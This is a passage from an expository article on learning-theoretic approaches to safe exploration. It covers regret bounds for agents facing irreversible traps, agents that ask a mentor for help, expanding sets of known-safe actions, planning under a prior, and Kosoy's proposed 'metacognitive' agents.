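In the general case, the agent discounts a reward n rounds ahead by a factor of γⁿ, so its effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Ignoring other factors, its total regret is of order h^(3/4) and its number of delegations is usually of order h^(1/4). When h is 100 million, the regret is one million, or 0.01 per round, and the agent delegates only 100 times. But the regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, and the bound guarantees a regret of 0.01 per round only once h reaches about 10²⁰.

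With delegation, regret is still measured against the optimal policy, so the agent has to outperform a mediocre advisor. In a bandit, for instance, no action is a trap, so an advisor who acts at random is sane, but an agent that always delegates has linear regret. Delegation also narrows the class to worlds in which the advisor is sane. The program has to check the hypotheses one by one, so it is feasible only for a fairly short list.

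An advisor who acts sensibly when working alone may not do so when taking over from the agent. For example, the agent might build half of a nuclear reactor that the advisor doesn't understand, then delegate the next step to the advisor. In 2018, Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of the reasoning behind each action, which the agent would treat as part of the world. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of it in the diary, so the agent wouldn't either. Kosoy noted that this idea still needed a formal analysis.

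### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds.

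They assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in a situation at distance D from the current one, the payoff differs by at most L·D from the payoff of what the mentor would do in the current one. This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose L is 1 and situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal intervals. There are two actions, and one of them is safe throughout each interval, regardless of which is safe in the neighbouring intervals. The other causes a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the interval and 1 in 40,000 on average.

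An agent that has asked the mentor in only 100 of the intervals has to guess in the rest, so over a million rounds it chooses wrongly about 500,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value.

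The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension, the measure of complexity introduced earlier. The situations must also not be too concentrated, or else the class must satisfy a stricter condition. The agent then learns to predict the mentor by multiplicative weights, asking the mentor occasional questions at random. It follows its prediction only if it has already seen the mentor choose the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks. Learning to predict the mentor limits the number of mistakes, and the comparison with similar situations limits the harm each mistake can do.

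*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow separate paths. If the mentor presses the good button and the agent presses the bad one, all of the agent's later losses count toward its regret. As with a copied policy, one early divergence can reduce the reward in every later round, so an error can add up to T times its probability to the expected regret. The method still gives sublinear regret because the total probability of harm from the agent's mistakes goes to zero.

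If n numbers describe each situation, regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T rounds, ignoring other factors. For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 when n is 1 and 534,000 when n is 10. The agent also needs a reliable measure of how similar two situations are, which amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues describe such detection as a major open problem.

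This remedy keeps a regret bound but compares the agent with the mentor's policy instead of the optimal one. It also does not meet the regret criterion's time limit, because the 2024 algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a finite list that approximates the whole class. With a million rounds, n = 1 and a VC dimension of 10, this list can contain about 10⁵⁶ policies under the proof's bound.

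Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that can learn to outperform its mentor. Mentee considers all computable environments. It is more likely to let the mentor act when it expects to learn more from the mentor's next actions. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. The guarantee applies only in the limit, and no program can run the agent exactly.

Letting the mentor do the exploring protects an agent better against dangerous plans that are complicated and unfamiliar than letting the mentor veto dangerous actions, though a veto would be simpler. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may fail to recognize such a plan as dangerous even though they would never carry it out themselves.

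### Widening a set of safe actions

If no mentor is available, the agent can start from actions that its designer knows to be safe. Exploring these may reveal that other actions are safe, and exploring those may reveal more. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this approach the expanding safety envelope, and proposes to compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way.

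Suppose a crane can safely lift 10 tonnes, and the strain on its cable changes by at most a known amount per tonne. By measuring the strain at 10 tonnes, the agent may learn that 12 are safe, and by measuring it at 12, that 15 are. But if loads between 20 and 25 tonnes make the crane sway dangerously, the agent may never find out that 30 would be safe. The benchmark then excludes the 30-tonne load, so the agent incurs no regret for not lifting it. With a rich prior, the agent can at best discover new safe actions approximately.

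Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a bound for a related problem with two choices. In each round, the agent sees a situation x and either abstains, which earns 0, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, x = 0, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Their agent follows the policy only within a region around 0 whose size grows with the horizon, and only where its evidence doesn't show that doing so is harmful.

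The agent can still make mistakes inside this region, but the distance from 0 limits how bad they are. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its expected regret is sublinear. This bound keeps the original benchmark, which is the better choice in every round. The bound depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

Liaw and Plaut also show why the agent needs both caution and some familiar situations. If the average distance from 0 is infinite, there is a reward function under which any agent that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. If every situation lies at distance T, caution doesn't help. Suppose T is 1,000, L is 1, and acting earns either 1 every time or −999 every time. An agent that never acts forgoes 1,000 points in the first case, and an agent that acts even once loses at least 999 in the second. The two-button problem therefore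 arises even when the agent can safely do nothing.

Earlier work on safe fallback policies often relies on a known gap between the accident limit and the fallback policy's accident rate. Suppose the limit is 3% of rounds and the fallback policy causes accidents in 2%. The agent can then explore in about 1% of rounds, even if every experiment ends in an accident. This works when the specification limits the average accident rate, but not when it forbids even one accident.

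### Planning under a prior

The agent can also maximize its average reward under a prior instead of trying to do well under every hypothesis. If X has a probability of 90%, it presses A. Its expected regret is then 0.1T, which is the lowest any policy can achieve, but its regret is T if Y is true.

Such an agent can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action earns 0.5 in every round. The other earns 0 forever with probability 1/2, and otherwise begins to earn 1 at some unknown round. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once in the first round, then taking whichever action looks better, has an expected value of 0.5875 per round, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the second action has failed in round 100, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying, even if the action would have started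 to earn 1 in round 101.

This answers the critic's worry about nuclear war, but only if the prior is good. Kosoy's original complaint about AIXI also applies again, because good average performance need not mean good performance in the one actual world. Since exact planning with traps is NP-hard, an efficient program has to approximate. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests judging approximate planners relative to a fixed baseline policy. If the baseline earns 0.4 per round and the best possible average is 0.8, a planner that earns 0.7 achieves three quarters of the possible improvement.

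### Learning about computations

An agent may be unsure which action is a trap only because it hasn't calculated for long enough. Suppose it knows that button A is the good one if a certain long calculation ends in an even number, and that button B is the good one otherwise. The agent can run the calculation before it presses either button. Running the wrong program first wastes time but does no permanent damage. An agent can therefore learn about computations by trial and error even if the physical world is full of traps, as long as running programs has no harmful side effects.

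Kosoy's candidate for a final standard of good agency builds on this idea. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes "metacognitive" agents, which can run programs and observe the results as well as act in the world. The agent's prior about the physical world can be a program, so the agent learns what its prior implies by learning about computations. It can then use this knowledge to approximate the best plan under the prior.

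A more detailed sketch by Kosoy divides the agent into three parts. A simulator runs programs on request. A learner chooses which ones to run and, when its computing budget is exhausted, writes a program for a controller. The controller then deals with the outside world. The hypotheses now concern the results of computations, and they may leave some of those results open. Write ℓ(τ) for the agent's expected loss with a budget of τ steps, and ℓ*(τ) for the lowest expected loss that any choice of the learner's final output could have achieved. Both are worst cases over whatever the true hypothesis leaves open. In simplified form, the standard requires

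average of ℓ(τ) − ℓ*(τ) over all budgets τ below N ≤ ε(N),

where ε(N) goes to zero as N grows. The rate may depend on the hypothesis, for example on how long it takes to run the computations that would test it.

The standard is a regret bound for mathematics, with computing time in place of rounds of play. For the physical world, it requires only the best plan under the prior. If X and Y are equally likely and no calculation would change that, an agent that presses either button meets the standard.

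Some classes of computations are known to be learnable, including finite automata, which are simple machines that read their input one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. An algorithm can identify an unknown automaton if it can run the machine on chosen inputs and receive a counterexample whenever its current guess is wrong. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of states. If an agent's task is to predict the outputs of a series of programs, every wrong prediction supplies a counterexample. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether a similar method could support planning under a prior. Logical induction, an earlier method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, has guarantees about beliefs in the limit but no useful convergence rates, and its guarantees do not cover how well an agent achieves its goals.

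Kosoy's sketch specifies what the learner should achieve but gives no algorithm for achieving it. It also does not account for the side effects of running programs, such as a simulation that contains something harmful by the agent's own values. Kosoy considers it unlikely that anything inside the learner could learn to attack other computers, because the learner receives no observations from outside during training.

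The choice of prior remains a greater difficulty. With more computation, an agent can work out more of what its prior implies, but it can't determine whether that prior suits the actual world. If the prior is bad enough, the agent could meet the standard perfectly and still enter a trap with its first action.
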